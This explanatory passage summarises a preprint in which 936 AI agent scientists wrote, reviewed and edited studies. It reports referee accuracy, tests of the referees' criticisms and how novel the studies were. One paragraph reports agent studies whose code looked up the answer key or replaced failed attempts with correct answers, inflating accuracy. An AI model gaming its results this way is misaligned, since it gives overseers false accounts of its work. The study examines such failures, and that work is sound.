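The largest comparison of reading studies with running their code comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues at alphaXiv, MIT and other institutions. The figures below are from Maier's detailed account of it, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026). Over 12 weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, most of them on small language models, and shared their code and data. The agents also reviewed one another's work, and one laboratory's agents founded a journal.

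The journal's AI referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If every objection to a corrected version was a mistake, their balanced accuracy was 53%, close to the 51.4% that Luo and colleagues' auditor managed with papers alone. That assumption may be slightly harsh, because the corrected versions disclosed the weakness, and a referee could still fairly object to it. But an editor needs to know whether the authors have hidden a problem or admitted it, and couldn't tell from the referees' objections.

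A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data.

| Criticism | Number tested | Overturned the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' labels were somewhat informative, since major criticisms were more than twice as likely to be fatal as minor ones. But half of the major criticisms did not overturn the main conclusion, and about a quarter of the fatal ones were labeled "minor", so an author who answered only the major criticisms would have missed them. The persona and TabPFN agents had the same difficulty telling fatal criticisms from small ones. Running a test for each criticism is one way to sort them.

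Reading the code without running it also helped. When the referees were offline because their credits had run out, the journal's AI editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own study, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

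Rerunning a study's code can't show whether its conclusions are justified. Agents that audited the studies' main numbers reproduced every one they tested, yet the conclusions often claimed more than the results supported. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, and rerunning its code will give the same inconclusive result.

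The experiment compared its agents' research with human research using only the text of the papers, a weakness that its own referees exposed. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. According to Maier, that finding comes from two Gemini models that read 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints without running any code. They scored the agent studies 2.01 points higher out of ten for rigor and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones.

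A separate count of studies on continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without losing old skills) found a much larger gap in new ideas. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new method, benchmark or other concept, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. Survivorship bias may explain some of that gap, because major conferences, which tend to favor new methods, had accepted all the human papers, while the agent studies had passed no such filter.
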